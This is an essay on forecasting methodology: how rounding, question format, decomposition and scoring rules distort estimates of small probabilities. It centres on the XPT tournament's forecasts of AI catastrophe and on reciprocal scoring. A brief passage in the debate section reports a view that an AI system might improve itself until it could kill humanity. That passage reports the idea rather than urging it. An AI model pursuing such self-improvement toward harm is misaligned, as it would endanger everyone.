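People also round when nothing forces them to. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari developed a way to account for this, using data from a large survey of older Americans. An answer of 10% may mean exactly 10% or something nearby, so they treat each answer as an interval and set its width from the same person's answers to many other questions. If those are all multiples of ten, the 10% could mean anything from about 5% to 15%. If they include numbers like 3% and 12%, it probably means a much narrower range.

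The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people answer 50% to say that they have no idea, as they would with the phrase "fifty-fifty", rather than to give a probability. This matters most for rare events, because 50% is far from any plausible answer. If 90 people put a risk at 1% and ten others write 50% to mean "don't know", the average is 5.9%. The median stays at 1%, which is one reason to report medians.

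A median can also hide a cluster of much lower answers. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which it asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, but the median was around 15%. Some people who answered 1% may have meant one in a hundred, while others may have meant "hardly any chance" and written the smallest number that came to mind. Answers in FRI's second format suggest that the probabilities behind those two meanings could differ enormously.

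Rounding can make a group's median look more certain than it is. One reader of FRI's announcement noticed that the 95% confidence interval around the superforecasters' median for total extinction risk was narrow, with an upper bound only twice the lower one. Another explained that such an interval is narrower when more answers bunch around the middle, and rounding makes them bunch. If 60 of 100 forecasters say exactly 1%, 20 say less and 20 say more, almost any similar group would also have a median of 1%. The interval shows how much the median would vary between groups of forecasters, not how unsure each forecaster is.

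Rounding can hide or exaggerate a policy's effect. If a treaty lowers everyone's belief from 1.2% to 0.9%, and everyone rounds to the nearest whole percentage, the recorded risk is 1% both times and the treaty seems useless. If someone who rounds to multiples of five moves from 7.6% to 7.4%, the recorded risk falls from 10% to 5%, so a true effect of 0.2 percentage points looks like an effect of five.

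### Splitting an event into parts

Probability estimates also change when a questioner describes the same event in more detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler based support theory, their 1994 theory of judgment, on this effect. In one of their experiments, students estimated the share of deaths in the United States that have natural causes. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook, and they then give each part some probability of its own.

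The same inconsistency can appear in forecasts of catastrophe. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for a new kind of forecasting tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn against giving a war in the next three years a lower probability than the forecasts for each year imply, or giving a war anywhere a lower probability than the forecasts for each region imply. A survey that asks separately about extinction through AI-designed pathogens, AI-controlled weapons and a loss of control over AI systems will probably produce a higher total than one that asks a single question about extinction by AI.

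The way a questioner divides up the possibilities affects the probabilities people give, even when those have to add up to 100%. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), found that people lean towards giving every category an equal probability. They seem to start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. With two categories, "extinction" and "no extinction", the starting point for extinction is 50%. If the questioner splits survival into four categories, such as flourishing, stagnation, decline and collapse, the starting point for extinction drops to 20%. Someone who has thought about the subject for years will probably adjust much further than someone new to it.

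Breaking an event into a chain of steps usually lowers its estimated probability, whereas breaking it into alternatives usually raises it. If a catastrophe requires four steps, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance given the ones before it, the result is about 6%. People who find 50% a comfortable answer can arrive at a low number this way without having judged the catastrophe unlikely. Neither method is wrong in itself, and listing alternatives may remind forecasters of dangers they had forgotten. But forecasters comparing two futures need to break both down in the same way. If they give the baseline risk as a single number but estimate the remaining dangers under a treaty one by one, the treaty could appear to increase the risk.

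Researchers can partly repair such inconsistencies by adjusting a person's answers until they obey the rules of probability, for example by shrinking the parts until they add up to the whole. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, an experiment with both real forecasts and events of known probability, this adjustment always improved accuracy. People whose original answers were more consistent also tended to be more accurate, so a consistency check gives some evidence of whose numbers to trust before any outcome is known. However, the check can't detect an error that affects the whole and the parts equally, so someone could divide all their risks by a thousand and still pass it.

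### Remedies, and how far anyone has tested them

The most direct remedy is to give small probabilities more room on the response scale. On an ordinary line from 0 to 100%, everything below 1% occupies a hundredth of the length. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to each factor of ten, so 0.01% is as far from 0.1% as 1% is from 10%. A magnified scale keeps the ordinary line but enlarges its lowest stretch. Researchers can also ask first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then for a number within that range. All of these formats let people express a tiny risk, but they may also encourage people to give one, since people can take six divisions below 1% as a sign that the answer could well lie there.

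Karger and colleagues see the difficulty of estimating small probabilities as partly psychological. People usually ignore very small probabilities but give them too much weight once a question draws attention to them, so asking about extinction may itself raise the estimate. They propose asking forecasters to name the number of deaths that they think has a 1% or 0.1% chance, instead of giving a probability for a fixed number of deaths. They also propose using diagrams that spell out the steps to a catastrophe, scoring forecasts with the log score, and having forecasters practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

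In simulated worlds, researchers know the true probabilities. Avital Morris, in a post written with FRI about its plans after the tournament, describes using such worlds to test whether good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a thousandfold difference. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't, society should treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger. A reader replied that the mistakes are probably mostly overstatements, because people rarely think about anything as unlikely as one in a hundred million. They might say 0.001% when they mean something far smaller, but would seldom do the reverse. If so, treating a stated 0.000001% as 0.001% guards against understatement, which is uncommon, but adds to the more common problem of overstatement.

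Comparison with known rare events can raise an estimate as well as lower it. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. This was much closer to the true figure, which Karger put at around 1 in 50,000. In FRI's survey, estimates were far lower with the comparisons, but nobody knows the true answer there. Karger did not claim that comparisons help on average.

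In the risk ladder experiments, comparison risks reduced the worst overestimates but did not make people's numbers agree better with their own ratings on other scales. If the examples had helped people express a stable underlying belief, we would expect better agreement. Simply pulling high answers down would also reduce overestimates of rare hazards, even for someone who had no idea which hazards were rarer.

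Other tests concern probabilities that are not especially small. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled the information each participant saw, so that answers could be compared with a correct one. They found that ordinary people's intuitions could be highly accurate, but that accuracy depended strongly on how the question was asked. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in four years of geopolitical tournaments. The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%, so this improvement is weak evidence that training helps people forecast rare events.

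FRI has been working on the missing test, a large experiment led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov that compares ways of asking about events with low and moderate probabilities. Karger said early data suggested that some methods produce more accurate low forecasts than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and he did not know whether the result would hold up. In September 2025, FRI still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its upcoming work.

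Even a good result there might not carry over to AI catastrophe, because forecasters can use last year's lightning deaths to estimate this year's but have no such record for extinction by AI. Karger hopes to work toward questions of that kind in stages, for instance by asking how likely lightning is to kill a random person fifty years from now, when technology may have made the old rate less relevant. This could identify a format that distorts beliefs less. A better format wouldn't help people who have no belief to report, though, and many members of the public may have first considered AI extinction when they were asked about it.

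### Format effects beside a one-point policy effect

The same members of the public gave both medians for the risk of extinction by AI, 2% in the first case and 1 in 30 million in the second. A policy that cut the risk by one percentage point would halve it if the first median were right, but such a cut would be impossible under the second, because one percentage point is 300,000 times the entire risk.

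Switching formats might change a policy's estimated relative risk reduction less than its absolute one. If the switch divides the baseline risk and the risk with the policy by the same factor, a policy that removes a tenth of the risk in one format also removes a tenth in the other. Researchers could check this by asking one group for both conditional forecasts as percentages and another group for both as "1 in X". But small effects are awkward to express as "1 in X". If the baseline is 10%, or 1 in 10, a fall to 9% is about 1 in 11.1 and a fall to 9.9% is about 1 in 10.1, and few people would write either number unprompted.

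Experts may well be far less affected by question format than the public, whose estimates shifted 600,000-fold. But the tournament's experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI, and if a change of format merely halved that number, the estimate would fall by 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the policy is supposed to achieve.

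## How many outcomes it takes to tell two probabilities apart

Suppose question format doesn't distort anyone's answers. One forecaster gives a 10% chance to every event in a long series, another gives 9%, and one of them is exactly right. It takes about 9,700 events for the right forecaster to have a 95% chance of having the better score. If the second forecaster says 9.9% instead, it takes about 970,000.

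### The penalty for a slightly wrong number

Call the true probability p and the forecast q. The expected Brier score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The statistician David Aldous builds on this identity in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2021). Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid the first part, p(1 − p), because someone who knows that an event has a 10% chance still doesn't know whether it will happen. The second part, (q − p)², is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. An error of one percentage point adds 0.01², or 0.0001, whatever the true probability is. For an event with a 10% chance, the first part is 0.09, which is 900 times as large.

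For the log score, the penalty is the expected score of someone who reports p minus the expected score of someone who reports q:

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

When the error is small, this is close to (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), so a one-percentage-point error adds a larger penalty near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Both penalties are zero only when q equals p, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call such scoring rules proper.

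### From the penalty to a number of questions

Suppose two forecasters answer the same N questions, and every event has true probability p. One forecaster says p each time, and the other gives the same wrong probability each time, off by d. Subtracting one total Brier score from the other shows that the forecaster whose probability is closer to the share of events that happened scores better. The correct forecaster therefore loses only if that share differs from p by more than half of d in the direction of the other forecaster's probability.

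The share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). A normally distributed quantity strays more than 1.645 standard deviations in a given direction 5% of the time. For a 95% chance of the right result, half of d must therefore equal 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/N), which gives

N ≈ 4 × 1.645² × p(1 − p) / d²

| True probability | Rival's forecast | Brier penalty per question | Log penalty per question | Questions needed (Brier) |
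|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.037 | 97 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 1,070 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.0001 | 0.00059 | 9,700 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 27,000 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 0.000001 | 0.0000056 | 970,000 |

In the third row, we would expect about 970 of the 9,700 events to happen, and the forecaster who said 10% wins if at least 922 do. With only 100 questions, that forecaster wins if ten or more events happen, and the chance of that is about 55%, only slightly better than a coin toss.

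These figures are approximate because the formula replaces the exact distribution of outcomes with a normal curve, which is less accurate when only a handful of events happen. The number of questions needed also depends on which probability is true. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 1,070 questions if the truth is 1%, but about 2,120 if it is 2%, because outcomes vary more at 2%. Real questions have different true probabilities, so for them the formula uses the average of p(1 − p). If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, detecting a one-point error takes about 18,000 questions.

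Switching to the log score doesn't help much. It penalizes small errors near zero more heavily, but it also varies more from question to question. Telling 1% from 2% with the log score takes roughly 1,400 questions if the true probability is 1% and 1,700 if it is 2%. That is more questions than with the Brier score in the first case and fewer in the second.

The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. If one war or recession determines the answers to fifty of them, those fifty provide little more information than one. The Good Judgment Project's tournaments took four years to produce the 380 questions that Friedman and colleagues used in their rounding tests. At that pace, 9,700 questions would take about a century and 970,000 about ten thousand years. If all 380 had been about events with a 10% chance, they would have been enough to distinguish 10% from 15%, but not from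 anything much closer.

The record is even shorter for the XPT, the tournament on existential risk. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall. Thirty-eight yes-or-no events, each with a 10% chance of happening, would be enough to tell a forecast of 10% from one of 26%. The two groups could therefore differ considerably in skill and still perform equally well on so few questions.

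Under the formula, when probabilities are small, the number of events that must happen, as opposed to the number of questions, depends almost entirely on the relative difference. This is why the two readings of "one percent" differ so much in difficulty. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 11 occurrences, and telling 10% from 9% takes about 970. Detecting a 1% relative reduction takes about 100,000, whether the baseline risk is 10% or 1%.

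### Comparing worlds with and without a policy

Scoring two forecasters is easier than measuring a policy effect, because in the scoring contest one of the two numbers is correct by construction. An experimenter who wants to know whether a treaty lowers the risk from 10% to 9% knows neither rate beforehand and has to estimate both. The usual formula for the size of each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

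Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the treaty. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that four out of five such experiments would detect the effect if it is real. The formula gives about 13,500 worlds with the treaty and as many without it. We would expect about 1,350 catastrophes in the worlds without the treaty and 1,215 in the worlds with it. For a fall from 10% to 9.9%, each group would need about 1.4 million worlds.

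Medical researchers can recruit that many patients, but forecasters of AI catastrophe can observe only one outcome. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 9% or 10%. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the probability that 9% was right rises from 50% to 50.3%. If it does happen, the probability that 10% was right rises only to 53%.

Because we can observe only one world, the alternative is to judge forecasters on many other questions and trust them on this one. This assumes that their skill carries over. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question that assumption in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would change their minds about aliens, because skill at forecasting elections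 is little evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even if skill did carry over, a track record would not reveal a habit of overestimating rare risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They conclude that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the log score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score.

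In their calculation, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly there. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage over all events is on the order of ε² under the log score and ε³ under the Brier score. This advantage shows only when it is larger than the luck in each forecaster's average score. That luck shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives the hundred million and the trillion. The calculation leaves out constant factors, and including them raises the numbers for the same set-up to about two billion and two trillion.

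But Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast two different sets of events. F might get an easy set and G a hard one, and most of the outcomes in those enormous numbers are needed to average out this luck. If both forecast the same events, they give identical answers to 99% of the questions, so only the events with probabilities below 1% affect the difference between their scores.

For the same events, F's average advantage under the Brier score is ε³/3, and the variance of the difference between the two scores is about ε⁴/3. The number of questions needed is then 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000. Under the log score, the average advantage and the variance are both about ε²/4, so the number needed is about 110,000.

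| Forecasts needed | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, constants left out | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Same events, counting only those below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

So about a thousand well-chosen questions would be enough, if they were all about events with a true probability below 1%. This estimate is rough, because only about five of the thousand events would happen, and the normal curve fits such small counts poorly. A large research project could still ask a thousand questions, though no project could ask a trillion.

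Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point holds for ordinary track records, which contain few such questions. F and G also agree exactly on everything above 1%, which no two real forecasters do. Across all the questions, G's floor worsens its Brier score by an average of 0.0000003. Being perfect below 1% but off by one percentage point everywhere else would worsen a forecaster's score by about 300 times as much. G would rank ahead of that forecaster, even though G's probabilities for rare disasters may be thousands of times too high.

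The log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in very small probabilities. If the true risk is one in a million and somebody says 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.0001, the same as for saying 51% when the truth is 50%. The log penalty is about 0.01, which is 50 times the log penalty for the 51% forecast. The reverse mistake, saying one in a million when the truth is 1%, has a log penalty of about 0.08. This sensitivity is one reason Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer the log score for existential risks.

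Narayanan and Kapoor object that this asymmetry will lead a forecaster with only a vague range in mind to choose the higher end, to avoid the heavier penalty. They acknowledge in a footnote that the best answer under a proper scoring rule is the average of the range. Someone equally torn between 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% should report 0.37%, well above the middle value of 0.1%. The average is also the right probability to bet on, so reporting it doesn't distort a cost-benefit analysis. But a reader who takes 0.37% for the forecaster's typical guess will think the forecaster is more worried than they are.

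### Orders of magnitude are easier

Large differences between small probabilities take far fewer outcomes to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no events would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, if the first forecaster were right, and almost 1 if the second were. The evidence therefore favours the second forecaster by about 20 to one. If exactly one of the 300 had happened, it would have favoured the first by about 500 to one.

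The same 300 non-events hardly separate 1% from 0.9%, because the chance of seeing no events is 0.049 at 1% and 0.066 at 0.9%. They are also weak evidence about forecasts below 0.1%. It takes about 3/p non-events to count against a forecast of probability p as strongly as 300 count against a forecast of 1%. That is 3,000 for a forecast of 0.1% and three million for a forecast of one in a million.

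This gives researchers a practical way to check people who assign high probabilities to many rare dangers, provided the dangers are independent and somebody wrote the forecasts down in advance. It can show that the events a forecaster puts at 1% happen much less often than that. Applying the same correction to that forecaster's probability of AI catastrophe again assumes that they overestimate this risk to a similar degree.

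Scoring rules have a deeper limitation when a catastrophe forecast covers a whole range of outcomes, such as how many people the next pandemic will kill. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that two forecasts can have almost the same expected score and yet differ by any amount in how they treat the most extreme outcomes. For example, a forecaster could take an accurate forecast of the death toll and mix in, with a weight of one in a million, another forecast that makes enormous tolls much more likely. The expected score would barely change, and a smaller weight would change it even less. But the mixed-in forecast would account for almost all of the probability of large enough death tolls.

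The proof concerns how quickly the probability falls beyond any given death toll. It doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, where a proper score separates any two probabilities if there are enough outcomes. It also doesn't rule out asking for the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, since a scoring rule can reward an honest answer.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that using several scoring rules together doesn't remove the problem. They propose checking directly whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often, and by as much, as the forecasts implied. They tried this on rainfall forecasts in Europe, where weather stations record many heavy downpours. When extremes are scarce, the method has little data to compare. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), evaluating rare events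 can take large samples even with suitable scores.

### Why the winner is often not the best forecaster

If a tournament cannot distinguish small errors, its winner may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous showed this by simulating a tournament of 100 questions, with true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Each contestant had a typical error. For example, when the true probability was 35%, a contestant with a typical error of ten points would say either 25% or 45%, at random.

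In a contest between two people, the better forecaster usually wins. Someone with a typical error of 10 points beats someone with a typical error of 15 points about 78% of the time. But when Aldous entered 300 contestants, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

This is because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and with so many of them a few will be lucky. Aldous gives an example in which all 100 events have a 50% chance and each contestant's score is the sum of their Brier scores. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random expects to score about 26 but has around a 15% chance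 of beating the perfect forecaster. Among 300 contestants with a range of errors, the winning score will probably be around 23, better than the perfect forecaster's 25.

The effect is weaker when nobody is very accurate. When Aldous gave the contestants typical errors between 15 and 45 points, the better forecasters won more often than the worse ones, although winners were still less concentrated among the best forecasters than one might expect. His model also assumes that contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. The superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project picked for their results in one year, stayed accurate in later years. If they had been mainly lucky, most of them would have fallen back towards the average.

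A consistent record over several tournaments is therefore much better evidence than a single win. But it only identifies people whose errors are smaller by several percentage points. In Aldous's tournament, a perfect forecaster's expected total score is 16.75, and being off by one percentage point on every question adds only 0.01.

Prizes for first place also give contestants who care only about winning a reason to exaggerate their forecasts. Exaggerated forecasts score worse on average than honest ones but are more likely to get an exceptionally good score.

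### Scoring forecasts without outcomes

Because outcomes arrive slowly, and in the case of extinction too late to score anyone, some researchers score forecasters against one another's forecasts. The main method, reciprocal scoring, comes from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Everyone can learn their score as soon as the forecasts are in, even on a question about the year 2100.

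The method works only if the best way to predict the other team is to work out the true answer. The paper illustrates how this can fail with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same number for how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, all look it up quickly and say 100 million, or all say zero without thinking. Once the others have settled on any of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful research, and everyone expects such research to lead to the same number, their best choice is to do it too.

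The paper also gives a formal model. Each forecaster cares somewhat about the truth, with weight α, and somewhat about the prize for being close to the group's average, with weight π. The best report is then a weighted average of two guesses:

report = [α × (best guess of the truth) + π × (best guess of the group's average)] / (α + π)

In the model, each person's evidence is unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too high as too low. Each person therefore expects the others to centre on the truth, so the two guesses coincide and honest forecasts earn the prize. If everyone's evidence is too high by the same amount, all the forecasts are too high by that amount. Payments based on agreement can't correct this shared error, because the two guesses still coincide and everyone still earns the prize.

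The designers considered other ways the method could fail. People might ignore a fact that only they know, because the other team's median won't reflect it. Large teams that share information reduce this risk. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Friends on different teams might also coordinate their answers, so the designers recommend keeping the teams anonymous.

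To test the method, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 deaths, that would be known within four weeks. One randomly chosen group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

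This evidence is too narrow to show that people can usefully predict their peers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants had reason to think the panel they were predicting was much better informed than they were, so the natural way to match it was to aim for the truth. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other might behave differently. The ten outcomes were also far too few to detect a small loss of accuracy on other kinds of question.

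Later work also scores forecasts against a better-informed target. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that may close at random after any forecast and pays nearly all participants according to how well they predicted the final forecast. That forecast stands in for the truth because the person who made it had seen all the others.

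People may learn to coordinate their reports when they can earn more that way than by being honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) that used a related method. Players privately received a simple piece of information and earned money when their reports fitted together. Over repeated rounds, they quickly settled on false reports that paid more. A group paid a flat fee was more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy. Telling the truth also took no effort, so a flat fee might work less well when forecasters have to research a hard question.

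Karger, Monrad and colleagues also tried reciprocal scoring on questions nobody could ever settle. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill that year, and how many it would kill under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

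The baseline could be checked, and it was too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The forecasters had considered a number that high possible, but the shortfall of about 99,000 was more than twice the largest reduction they estimated from any policy, just over 40,000 deaths. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Their ranking of the policies may still have been roughly right, because an error in the baseline doesn't necessarily change the order. But both teams underestimated the epidemic, and their forecasts agreed so closely that comparing them would not have revealed the error.

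### Applying reciprocal scoring to existential risk

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's 2022 proposal would use the method throughout a tournament on existential risk. Forecasters would answer each long-run question and also predict the other team's answer. Teams would also search for short-run questions that help them forecast long-run dangers. Forecasters would expect clearly different futures depending on the answer to a good short-run question, and either answer would reduce their disagreement. For AI catastrophe, one such question might be whether AI systems pass a hard programming test by 2030. A separate contest would reward explanations that make the other team's forecasts more accurate.

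In the last stage, teams would estimate how many percentage points each policy takes off the risk, because halving a 1-in-1,000 risk does more good than halving a 1-in-100,000 risk. In the proposal's example, which is admittedly guesswork, ordinary expert advice leads to a policy that cuts a 10% extinction risk to 8%, while the full set of methods leads to one that cuts it to 5.7%. Confirming even this larger difference, between 8% and 5.7%, would take about 1,900 worlds under each policy.

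Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that teams may agree because they share a misconception. They consider this a more serious problem for policy effects than for explanations, because they can test explanations against short-run outcomes. They reject a suggestion that scoring rules should penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. They think forecasters should report what they believe, and policymakers can then decide how cautious to be.

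The XPT tried part of this by asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at predicting others put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses these figures and suggests that people who understood the opposing arguments best gave lower risks. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own forecast is near the middle of the group will predict the group well without understanding anyone's arguments. Someone with an unusually high forecast will predict the group badly, even if that forecast is right.

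Reciprocal scoring makes small differences easy to see, but only between a forecast and other people's opinions. A forecaster who says 9% when the other team's median is 10% can find out the same day that they were one point off, but not which number is closer to the true risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this problem to get worse as tournaments are repeated. The XPT's medians are now public, so participants in a future tournament could score well by starting from those numbers and adjusting them slightly for recent news. Their forecasts would then move closer together even if nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

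## How far forecasters disagree about AI catastrophe

The XPT is the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk so far. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, forecast the dangers of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, but the two groups still disagreed widely about AI at the end.

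### The tournament and its numbers

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second debate. Finally, participants read other teams' written arguments and revised their forecasts one last time. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, many of which asked for separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

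The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030 and used reciprocal scoring for later dates. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

For the questions on AI, a catastrophe meant that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that it reduces the population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians for the 88 superforecasters and roughly 30 AI experts who answered:

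| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters is smaller for later dates when measured as a ratio, but larger in percentage points. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters', a difference of only 0.02 percentage points. For extinction by 2100, it is eight times the superforecasters', a difference of 2.6 points.

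The experts also disagreed with each other. The middle half of their forecasts for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. About three quarters of superforecasters put the risk at 1% or less.

A policy that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore remove a third of the risk by the median AI expert's estimate of 3%. Such a cut would be impossible by the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, and by the estimates of the quarter of AI experts who put the risk at 0.25% or below. A 1% relative reduction is possible under any of these estimates, but it equals three basis points for the median expert and 0.38 for the median superforecaster. If that reduction cost a billion dollars, it would pass the threshold of 1.5 basis points that Rethink Priorities calculated under the median expert's estimate, but not under the median superforecaster's.

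The individual answers, which FRI published, vary far more than the quartiles suggest. Excluding answers of zero, the highest probability a superforecaster gave for extinction by AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave less than one in five million. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Answers about AI also tended to vary more than answers about nuclear war.

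Much of that range makes no difference to the policy claim. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at one in a trillion must both reject the claim that a policy would cut it by one percentage point, and the second person may just mean "no". The disagreement that matters here is between people who put the risk below 1% and people who put it at 3%, 12% or 50%.

### What the debate changed

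*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. People did change their minds on some narrower questions. The AI experts, for instance, cut their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million during the discussions.

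Sceptical teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others answered that an AI system might improve itself until it found a way, and that it might only need to succeed once. The teams also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter.

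That last disagreement accounts for only part of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. The comparison is imperfect because the follow-up asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it.

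Skill at predicting other people's forecasts is a weak guide to whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts on that measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, but this top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group who often discuss forecasts with one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

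### What the first resolved questions showed

On the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On AI, though, superforecasters and experts alike had expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off:

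| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result achieved on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

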